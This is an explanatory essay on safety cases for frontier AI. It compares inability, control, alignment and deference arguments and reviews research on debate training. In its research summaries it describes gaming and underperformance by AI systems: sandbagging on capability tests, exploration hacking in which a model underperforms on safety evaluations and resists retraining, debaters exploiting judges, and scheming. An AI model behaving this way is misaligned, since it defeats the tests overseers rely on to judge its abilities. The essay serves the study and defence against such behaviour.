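# AI control arguments as an alternative to safety cases that depend on unfinished alignment research

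## What are safety cases, control arguments and alignment arguments?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company responsible for the system usually writes one before a big decision, such as whether to open a plant or put an aircraft into service. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier" models) have taken up the idea. A developer making a control argument claims that its system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because the safeguards around it would hold. An alignment argument is instead the claim that the system could cause such harm but would not. The two arguments require different evidence, some of which does not exist yet.

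### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following rules about product design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The argument must be about outcomes, so a developer that has run the best available tests still has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable.

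Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". Their example is a less than one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Other writers avoid such figures, arguing that nobody can yet check them reliably for frontier AI. The argument holds only within the scope, which specifies who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long. To extend that period, called the deployment window, a developer has to make the case again. An independent party reviews the written case, and a board or regulator then decides.

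A tree of claims connects the objective to the evidence. In an invented example, a bank wants an AI assistant to answer customers' emails for six months. Its top claim is that the assistant will not cause any customer a serious loss in that time. No single test could establish this, so the bank splits the claim in two: the assistant will not give ruinous advice, and it will not make a payment that the customer did not ask for. Safety engineers call this step decomposition. It needs a supporting side-claim, which here is that customers cannot lose money through the assistant in any other way.

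The bank defends the payment half by arguing that the assistant is unable to make payments. To avoid experimenting on real accounts, it replaces this claim with a similar one that it can test, that the assistant cannot complete a payment in a copy of the bank's payment system. This step is called substitution, and its side-claim is that the copy works like the original. The new claim is specific enough for evidence to settle. The bank trains the assistant on recordings of clerks making payments, lets it try 500 times, and files a report showing that every attempt failed.

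A defeater is something that, if true, would undermine part of the case. The obvious one here is that the assistant could make payments but deliberately failed the tests, which is called sandbagging. If it did, the 500 failures don't show what the assistant can do, and every claim above them on that branch loses its support, even if the reasoning in between is sound. The advice branch is unaffected, but the top claim needs both branches. So the bank has to either find evidence that rules out sandbagging or record it as a doubt it accepts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until every potential defeater has been handled in one of those two ways.

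In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the same steps to a real danger, AI-assisted cyberattacks. They break the overall risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, then represent each scenario with hacking exercises that can test a model. They concentrate on the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

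### Sketches and finished cases

Finished safety cases for frontier AI are a long way from routine. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they do not know how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, and so cannot write full and correct safety cases. Much of the published work consists of safety case sketches, which are outlines of arguments in which some of the details and evidence are hypothetical.

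The main publisher of safety case sketches is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It gave its reasons in 2024 in *Safety cases at AISI*. The institute was interested in models more advanced than any that then existed, and every method for making such models safe depended on open scientific or engineering questions. Anyone writing a safety case for them had to assume the results of future experiments, or the availability of methods that nobody had yet developed. The institute still wanted sketches to be detailed, even if that required "significant guessing", because readers can find the holes in a detailed argument more easily than in a vague one. For example, a developer might say that a red team (people or models assigned to find ways in which a system or its safeguards could fail) tried to break the safeguards and could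 not. The strength of that evidence depends on where the model was running, which safeguards were in place and what the red team was free to do. A sketch has to specify these details, which critics can then challenge.

The guessing ties a sketch to one imagined system, so the institute also works on templates, which are rough arguments that a developer can fill in for its own model.

A sketch can help find which evidence is missing, even if it doesn't show that any system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say that their argument is not strong with current techniques, but writing it gave them the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. A case for an actual model also gives reviewers evidence about that model to assess. Google DeepMind published one arguing that a model lacks the abilities it would need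 for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) checked the case's logic, as they could have done with a sketch, and also weighed its evidence about the model's stealth and awareness of its own situation.

Companies that buy access to a model would also like such documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics firm that wants a frontier model to write code for its products. It concludes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, as one component of their own control argument, and that developers do not currently make such safety cases available.

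### Four kinds of argument

Much of this literature takes its categories from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper is concerned with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and sorts the possible safety arguments into four kinds. It illustrates them with a robber, who stands for the AI system, and the theft of a diamond, which stands for the catastrophe. Each kind of argument gives a different reason why the robber will not steal the diamond.

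An inability argument is the claim that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. To support it, a red team lists the strategies by which the system, or someone using it, might cause one. The red team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tests chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer trains the system to do the tasks, and it must still fail. That failure is strong evidence only if several other claims hold. The training must have drawn out the system's best performance, a process known as elicitation. The system must stay incapable for the whole deployment window, even if it learns or someone modifies it. And the red team must be roughly as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and AI systems it stands in for.

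In a control argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause the harm in question with the safeguards in place, even though it might without them. One precondition is that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief could run it without the safeguards. The developer then needs the same chain of claims as for an inability argument, applied to the system under restrictions. Clymer and colleagues pessimistically assume that some of the systems and users are pursuing the best strategy available to them for causing a catastrophe. The main advantage of control is that a developer who can show safety on that assumption does not have to establish that the system is aligned.

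An alignment argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, claims that an AI system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. The developer first shows that, wherever tests are reliable, the system's behaviour fits some property that would rule out catastrophe, such as always following the developer's rules. The developer then argues that the property will last through the deployment window, which is much harder. Rare inputs that never came up in testing may set off bad behaviour, and conditions in use may differ from those in the tests. The most difficult case is a system that behaves well only because it is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, since its test results would look excellent.

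Finally, the head of the security service may report that the diamond is secure. Similarly, in a deference argument, AI advisers whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers vouch for the safety of other AI systems. Someone still has to show that the advisers are giving their honest judgement, typically with a trustworthiness argument, so deference does not avoid the difficulties of alignment.

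Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first and then, as systems become more powerful, on control, trustworthiness and eventually deference. An inability argument is the simplest of the four, but it stops working once models become capable enough. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes how confidence falls as test results approach the level considered dangerous. Doubts about whether the tests measure the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging matter much more for a strong model than for a weak one. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability. By July 2026, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), several developers were reporting that their evaluations no longer ruled out a high risk of biological misuse.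 Those developers can no longer rely on an inability argument for that kind of harm.

Sketches have appeared in roughly the same order. Goemans and colleagues published an inability template, then Korbak and colleagues sketched a control case, which Buhl and colleagues place at the second stage of the progression. Buhl and colleagues followed with their own debate-based sketch for alignment. The categories can overlap. Buhl and colleagues note that their sketch could be classed as control, alignment or a mixture of the two, because it relies on training a system to be honest but also assumes that any remaining errors are as harmful as they could be.

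### What the ratings mean

Clymer and colleagues also rate sixteen examples of such arguments on practicality (how soon a developer could make the argument), maximum strength (how much confidence it could give) and scalability (how capable a system it could cover).

| Scale | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Needs research breakthroughs of a kind not seen before in the relevant fields | Needs research advances, but of a kind where steady progress has occurred and will probably continue | Needs no fundamental research advances, though it may need implementation work that a frontier AI company could finish within a year |
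| Maximum strength | Gives supplementary evidence only; stronger arguments must bring the risk down to an acceptable level | Can bring the risk down to an acceptable level together with other arguments of similar strength | Can bring the risk of catastrophe down to an acceptable level without other arguments |
| Scalability | Covers only systems that fall short of the moderate level | Covers systems that automate at least 50% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies | Covers systems that are collectively superhuman, with outputs that people cannot consistently and reliably evaluate |

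A "strong" practicality rating means that an argument is close to usable, not that it would convince anyone. The ratings are estimates from March 2024, and the practicality ratings are partly forecasts of how research would go. None of the sixteen arguments gets the highest rating on all three scales.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments based on tests of dangerous capabilities "strong" for maximum strength but "weak" for scalability. The maximum strength is high because a developer can show a wide margin of safety, the measured distance between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause the harm. Scalability is weak because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities in question. For practicality, they give a rating of "strong" in their summary but "moderate" to "strong" in their discussion, because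 developers can run the tests now but pinning down the assumptions behind them could take significant research.

Clymer and colleagues think that conservative alignment arguments for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances, while effective control measures probably will not. They rate control arguments "moderate" to "strong" on practicality. But a control argument relies on most of the same claims as an inability argument, including the claim that testers have successfully elicited the system's capabilities. UK AISI similarly expects that safety arguments for more capable systems will usually still depend on some claims about what the system cannot do. Buhl and colleagues repeatedly encounter technical problems when sketching safety cases, including whether testers are eliciting capabilities correctly and whether future models could sandbag.

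Control arguments avoid the need for research breakthroughs if existing methods can establish what a capable and possibly uncooperative model is unable to do. If those methods fall short, control arguments still depend on unfinished research, but to support claims about what a system can do rather than what it would do.

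## What evidence is missing from the published alignment sketches?

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues published the first detailed sketch of an alignment argument, which was based on debate. It concerns a hypothetical AI agent slightly better than people at AI research. An AI company sends the agent questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days to answer, and the agent returns something like a scientific paper. The agent might sabotage this work, for example by faking data, so the developer has to show that it is honest enough not to. Buhl and colleagues left two of the sketch's evidence boxes blank and filled others with proofs they hoped someone would write. They also said they did not know how to get one of the most important pieces of evidence. Some of the evidence they wanted has since become available.

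### How debate training works

Developers commonly train a model by having people judge its answers and rewarding the good ones. This stops working once people can no longer tell which answers are good. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge and rewarding whichever one convinces the judge. If an equally capable opponent can point out the flaw in a false answer, a debater should do better by telling the truth.

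In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has written a large piece of software. A second model reviews it and objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes a single step that relies on a library of existing code. Eventually they are arguing about which version of that library the company uses, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the software.

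A debate explores one branch of a huge tree of possible arguments. Its outcome is still evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are good at choosing branches, much as a single game of Go is evidence about which player is stronger.

Early experiments revealed a way for a dishonest debater to avoid losing, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. The debater breaks a false answer into subclaims so that both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. The debater divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims must be false. To show which, the opponent would have to find the factor, which is so hard that widely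 used encryption relies on the difficulty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability instead of having to identify the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, if all the ranges look equally likely, the estimator can give each a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. The prover has no better information, so it cannot profit by betting against any of these estimates, and together they imply that the number is not prime.

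Buhl and colleagues had this form of debate in mind when they wrote their sketch, which rests on four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong at most a fraction ε′ of the time.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

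In an equilibrium, neither debater could expect more reward by changing how it plays. "Honest" means only that the agent gives correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against it as much as a lie.

### Has training reached the equilibrium?

Training can reach an equilibrium between debaters with realistic computing power only if one exists. The 2018 results assumed unlimited computing power, so Buhl and colleagues left room for a better proof, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since supplied. They show that for any strategy the prover uses, the estimator has one that stops the prover from gaining on average by giving wrong answers. The estimator's strategy takes only moderately more computation than the prover's, as long as the prover uses few subclaims per round. But the proof does not provide a practical way to find that strategy, because it improves the estimator step by step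 by comparing its estimates with the truth, which would take an exponential amount of computation to work out.

Whether ordinary training would find the equilibrium is a separate question. Buhl and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that it would, but they call it weak. Computers can quickly solve games of this general type if someone can list all the strategies in a table, but nobody could list everything a language model might say in a debate.

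In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to debate as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages, with a stronger model checking the final subclaims. Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Its subclaims sometimes had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

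Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn from them, and argue that scale is not the only cause. That is hard to accept because, as they acknowledge, most of the work used a one-billion-parameter model, the debates were shallow, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 training iterations. They also say that the result does not refute the theory, which seems right, but it does show that a proof about equilibria does not guarantee that training will get near one.

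*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports more success with larger models and a simpler game. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model, instead of a person, decides the rewards.) One copy of a Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, another copy acted as critic and argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged which had won. Without a critic in training, the solver learned to mislead the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, but those answers would not be available for the tasks debate is meant for.

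Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns as evidence that training has settled down. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar check by playing earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other. The solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after roughly 25%. Yet accuracy had levelled off below the 77.3% that the same model could reach, and the researchers cannot explain why. The debaters may have stopped short of their best play, or perhaps their best play against that particular judge does not require being right, in which case the problem lies with the second claim.

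It is also unclear how much the benefits of debate depend on the equilibrium. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, picked the best of several outputs as a substitute for training. Optimising both sides gave about the same result as optimising only the side that proposes answers against a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. If Gould and colleagues are right, most of the benefit comes from having a critic, and experiments showing that debate helps are not evidence that the debaters are approaching an equilibrium.

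Buhl and colleagues claim that, if training settles in the wrong place, the main reason will be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviours during training so that they are never rewarded and reinforced. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues call the claim mostly a hunch and give no evidence for it, so it is one of the two blank boxes. Training could also get stuck in a mediocre equilibrium without any scheming by the model. The failure in Guan and Hou's work looks like ordinary trouble with learning, so the claim needs evidence.

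#### Exploration guarantees

To rule out exploration hacking, the developer would need evidence that the debaters are not giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues call such evidence exploration guarantees. They do not know how to get robust ones and describe this as a major gap. The approach is attractive because nobody has to define or detect scheming if the developer can show that the model could not have earned much more reward, provided the rewards are right.

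Buhl and colleagues list some early ideas for detecting exploration hacking. A developer could freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly drops, the prover probably was not exploration hacking. But the same system plays both roles during training, so this check could be falsely reassuring if the estimator was holding back too. Another idea is to sample a trusted model many times, measure how much better its best attempts are than its typical ones, and use this to estimate the minimum the agent should gain from further training. Other ideas involve examining the model's internals for signs that more training data would have an unusually large effect. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that some new method of looking inside models will be necessary.

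Exploration hacking was a hypothesis in 2025, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, have since demonstrated it in models they built for the purpose. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to do badly at coding whenever it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it saw the sign. They then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the lost ability, and the most strongly trained version resisted. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back in training if they know enough about their situation, though these models were much less inclined to act on it.

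The countermeasures that Jang and colleagues tested worked well. Other AI models could identify the resistant models from their outputs alone. Supervised training, in which the model copies worked examples instead of finding its own way to a reward, restored the coding ability within about 100 steps. The researchers warn that these models were easy cases because their private reasoning spelled out their underperformance.

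Debate poses a further difficulty because it is meant to train models on tasks for which people cannot reliably supply good examples. Worked examples from a weaker model might do instead. In the coding experiment, a smaller model produced the examples, but the researchers could select those that performed well, which they could not do for an open-ended research question. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have set out to build exploration-hacking models within AI debate itself, which would let developers test a proposed guarantee on something closer to the real problem.

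An exploration guarantee is a claim about what a model could do if it tried. Control arguments also depend on claims of this kind, so the alignment sketch has no advantage over them on this point. Both arguments would be stronger if developers could reliably establish what a possibly uncooperative model can do.

### Does winning the debate mean being right?

Even at the equilibrium, the agent's answers would still have to be correct, and debate is needed because nobody can simply check them. Buhl and colleagues argue for correctness indirectly, by comparing debate with an imagined procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has human judges, or a model imitating them, rule on every branch. Running this procedure would take far too many resources. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure would, and that those answers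 are mostly true.

One piece of evidence missing from the sketches was a proof that debate matches the procedure, mainly by defeating obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now have a theorem that goes a long way towards this. Three of the co-authors (Chen, Li and Xun) found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and a July 2026 revision has the corrected result. It shows that in every approximate equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds, the prover's answer is correct with a probability above 1 − 5δ, where δ is a small number that measures how often the theorem's assumptions may fail. The theorem assumes that the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim its argument might need, and that the argument is stable.

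Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *p* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ*p* of being wrong. An argument that depends on all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, since an error in any one of them can make the conclusion wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, where the whole result may depend on a single step, with conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4.

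The theorem's conditions are strict even for arguments as stable as this one. Each assumption may fail on at most a fraction δ/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where *d* is the number of levels into which the prover breaks down its argument. With δ = 0.001, which guarantees that over 99.5% of answers are correct, ρ = 4 and five levels, each assumption may fail on only about one question in four million. A developer could at least tell if training had gone wrong for this reason, because the prover's average payoff would fall below a known threshold.

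The second blank box is for evidence that stability holds. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since defined it precisely and argued that it is a natural requirement for fuzzy human judgements, but nobody knows which real research questions have stable arguments. Under the protocol, a prover with only an unstable argument loses even if its answer is right, so a lack of stability would make the agent less useful but not more dangerous. A company that wants to use the agent for research would still want to know how often right answers lose for this reason.

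The imaginary procedure might itself give wrong answers. Some truths are hard to defend by deduction, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project is promising. Buhl and colleagues worry more about false claims that look well supported. For example, a prover could use a term in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last step of a debate would miss the switch. Prover-estimator debate has no defence against this. Older forms of debate that allow cross-examination do have one, and Buhl and colleagues hope someone can combine the two.

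#### Errors by the judges

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would not, because the debaters would learn to exploit them. Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates on questions with known answers as evidence, although people who judge well in mathematics may not judge well elsewhere.

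*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports such trials on obscure developments in science and technology. In total, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the main experiment, reading a debate between two AI models raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These results support debate, but guessing would have scored 50%. Judges who are wrong 42% of the time could still provide a useful training signal if their mistakes were random. But many of the people judging any one topic had started from the same misconception, and errors that judges share don't average out.

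People could not judge every debate in a long training run, so the sketch has an AI model imitate human judges. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with a single adviser on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

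Training tests a judge more severely than a one-off evaluation does. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of the critic's arguments, the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report the same problem in a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues, where answers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

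Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to persuade the judge of whichever side was true, and it improved only slowly. They think the most important open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over from mathematics to subjects where nobody can check the answers. The sketch depends on debate working in those subjects.

The model that imitates the judges could also deliberately misrepresent human judgement. Buhl and colleagues would answer this with an inability argument, using tests to show that the judge model cannot do this. The alignment sketch would then depend partly on tests that might miss hidden capabilities, as a control argument does.

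### From an error rate to a safe deployment

An agent that was honest in training may behave differently once its work no longer resembles its training. In the sketch, the developer therefore uses debate on each answer and action and regularly retrains the agent with the same system of rewards. Buhl and colleagues ask only for evidence that the developer has set this up correctly, with frequent enough updates that reach every copy of the agent. This is mostly an engineering task, but more training cannot keep errors low if the rewards are wrong or the agent is exploration hacking, so the third claim needs all the evidence that the first two lack. Kenton and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since accuracy held up under long training with debate and fell without it. However, their test problems came from the same collection as their training problems, so the experiment did not test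 whether honesty survives a change in the work.

The last step is to show that the remaining errors are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues propose estimating how many bad actions it takes to sabotage a research project, then calculating how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. They call this calculation straightforward but give no numbers for it. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, ε is 0.001, and sabotage requires 10 bad actions in the same run. A run would then contain one bad action on average. If every action has the same chance of being bad, regardless of the others, the number of bad actions follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 10 or more is about 1 in 10 million. Runs in the sketch last about twelve hours, so a company doing two a day would expect to go more than ten thousand years without sabotage.

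Now suppose that nine runs out of ten are flawless and the tenth contains 10 bad actions. The average is still one bad action per run and ε is still 0.001, but the agent sabotages one run in ten, or roughly one every five days. This is the highest sabotage rate possible at that ε, because if runs average one bad action, at most a tenth of them can contain 10 or more. To lower that worst case to one run in 10 million, the developer would have to show that ε was one in a billion, a million times lower than before.

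Errors can cluster even when an agent intends no harm, because a misunderstanding at the start of a project may spoil everything that follows. An agent that intended sabotage would cluster its bad actions deliberately. Buhl and colleagues consider an agent that misbehaves specifically where the judges cannot catch it, and they respond by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible and that separate runs cannot coordinate. Neither assumption rules out clusters within a run. The calculation they describe would use a range of possible error rates instead of a single figure, so a full safety case could allow for clusters, but the developer would then need evidence about how errors are distributed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee would not provide that evidence, because it concerns the average over many questions.

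Buhl and colleagues mention other ways this step could fail. Continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do harm. The agent could also slip misleading but technically true statements into many papers over a long period.

All of this applies only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions cannot add up to unacceptable harm. If a single action could be disastrous, a low error rate is not enough, and retraining the agent afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably will not be deployed in low-stakes settings.

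### Why publish an argument that does not work yet?

Buhl and colleagues say that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on alignment arguments, since their own argument is not strong with current ones. They wrote it down anyway for several reasons. Some important uses of AI may be low-stakes, such as using an early, carefully confined system to research how to align more dangerous ones. Parts of the argument might also extend to high-stakes settings. And if AI systems end up doing most alignment research, people will have to evaluate the solutions they propose, which will be easier if those people already understand the problem.

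The sketch also divides a vague problem into separate parts. Pfau, one of its co-authors, explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the aim is to turn each assumption into a precise theoretical statement or a clean experiment, so that researchers can work on many of them in parallel. This has partly worked. Between May 2025 and late 2026, researchers produced a corrected theorem about obfuscated arguments, the first attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate, larger experiments with simpler debates, a demonstration of exploration hacking and trials with hundreds of human judges. They have not yet produced an exploration guarantee or evidence that real research questions have stable arguments, and the successful training experiments used tasks with checkable answers.

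UK AISI does not expect this type of argument to be enough for a safety case on its own. In its research agenda, guarantees about training are one part of a case, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals. Buhl and colleagues likewise suggest that several flawed arguments could together make a decent case, provided they are independent.

### Anthropic's interpretability and incentives sketches

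Anthropic had published shorter sketches in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), which considers models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. It outlines three ways to argue that such a model would not succeed in sabotage. One is a control argument, one relies on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and one relies on the incentives that training created. Like Buhl and colleagues, Grosse acknowledges the limits of the work, writing that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

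In the interpretability sketch, the developer looks inside the model for signs of sabotage, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The validation is hypothetical, as Grosse writes as if a red team had already tried to build misaligned models that could misbehave in a specific context without the tools catching them. A developer using this argument would have to run those exercises and get good results. It would also have to show that tools able to catch deliberately planted misbehaviour can catch misbehaviour that arises by accident in training, which may look different inside the model.

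The incentives sketch starts from what training rewarded. If nothing in training encouraged sabotage, the model is less likely to have learned it. Researchers still need to work out how models generalise, because a developer can list the behaviour it rewarded but cannot yet reliably predict what a model will do in situations that training never covered. The debate sketch is a broadly similar argument, but it avoids part of this problem by assuming that training continues throughout deployment.

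Anthropic has since given both ideas a more modest role. It lists training incentives under "prior expectations" about the model in the contents of a later risk report, and calls its interpretability investigations "exploratory" there.

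## What can a control argument show with tests that are possible today?

The alignment sketches need evidence about how a model will choose to behave when nobody can check its work, and researchers do not yet know how to get much of it. A developer making a control argument instead assumes that the model will attempt to cause harm, and tests whether the attempt would succeed. Developers can run such tests now, but counting failed attempts supports a much weaker claim than a safety case about catastrophes needs.

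### Assuming the worst about intentions

To cause harm deliberately, an AI system needs both the ability and the inclination. A developer can therefore prevent the harm by ruling out either one, as *near and medium term ai control safety cases* points out. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write the risk as a product of probabilities:

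risk = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes unacceptable harm, if it schemes)

An alignment argument is about whether the system will scheme. A control argument assumes that it will and considers only the chance that it gets past the safeguards. This assumption may greatly overstate the risk. If a developer could prove that its model had only a 1% chance of scheming, it could claim a risk a hundred times lower. But Balesni and colleagues see little agreement on how to make a strong alignment argument, or on whether it can be done, so they would use alignment evidence only to supplement a case based mainly on other arguments.

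Assuming the worst also makes each test more informative. Balesni and colleagues raise the possibility that a model misbehaves at only one in 10,000 opportunities. If testers gave it 300 opportunities, it would have a 97% chance of doing nothing wrong, yet over a million real opportunities it would misbehave about a hundred times. In a control test, the testers instead give the model a harmful goal and have it attack the safeguards, so every one of the 300 trials includes an attack.

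Control arguments assume the worst about a model's intentions, but not about its abilities. Redwood Research, which developed much of the early work on control, explains in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* that it tries to measure how good models are at carrying out harmful plans rather than assuming they are arbitrarily good. It has little choice, since no safeguard would pass a test against an opponent with unlimited abilities. But an error in measuring a model's abilities carries over into the conclusion, and the argument has no evidence about the model's intentions to compensate for it. If the safeguards include a trusted monitor, the developer also has to assume that the monitor behaves well and defend that assumption separately.

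### The claims behind a test result

Suppose the bank's next assistant is able to make payments, so the bank can no longer use an inability argument. The bank blocks every payment the customer has not confirmed, and argues that the assistant cannot get an unconfirmed payment through even if it tries.

Clymer and colleagues would start with two prerequisites. The restrictions must actually be in place, and the model's weights must be secure. A recent template in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that nobody may modify the system in a way that lets it use its dangerous abilities. The developer then has to defend the five claims behind an inability argument, now applied to the restricted system:

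1. If the system fails the proxy tasks, it could not carry out any of the harmful strategies that the red team has identified.
2. The system fails those tasks even after training to do them.
3. The training draws out the system's real abilities.
4. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for the whole deployment window.
5. The red team is roughly as good as the system and its users at finding strategies.

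Only the second claim is a test result. The bank can establish it this month by building a copy of its payment system, training the assistant to attack the block and recording what happens. The other four claims are reasons to think the result matters, and the bank needs them no matter how many of the assistant's attacks fail.

The training is harder to arrange for a control argument than for an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues prefer to train a system on examples of people doing the task. The bank's clerks could supply plenty of examples when it was testing whether its first assistant could make payments, but nobody can supply examples of an unconfirmed payment going through unless the block has already failed. The bank can train the assistant on parts of the task that people can do, then argue that it still could not do the whole task. Or it can reward the assistant for any progress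 it makes, but Clymer and colleagues regard failure after that kind of training as weaker evidence, because the training doesn't directly encourage a system to explore intelligently.

The claim about the deployment window covers both the system and its safeguards. A system may pick up new abilities from the people it works with, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing it or to forecast its progress. The safeguards can also get worse. Balesni and colleagues warn that people who check a system's actions become less vigilant when nothing has gone wrong for a long time, and suggest simulated attacks to keep them alert.

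Balesni and colleagues propose a contest in which a red team attacks, a blue team defends the safeguards and a judge decides which attacks count. The system goes into use when the red team has no further proposals that the judge accepts. This rule gives little assurance if the red team has stopped trying, which it may do because every serious flaw it reports could delay a product and its members may own shares in the company. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying the red team partly for the flaws it finds and bringing in outsiders, but they consider getting the incentives right an open problem. Even a well-motivated red team may fall behind as models improve.

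### How the ratings compare

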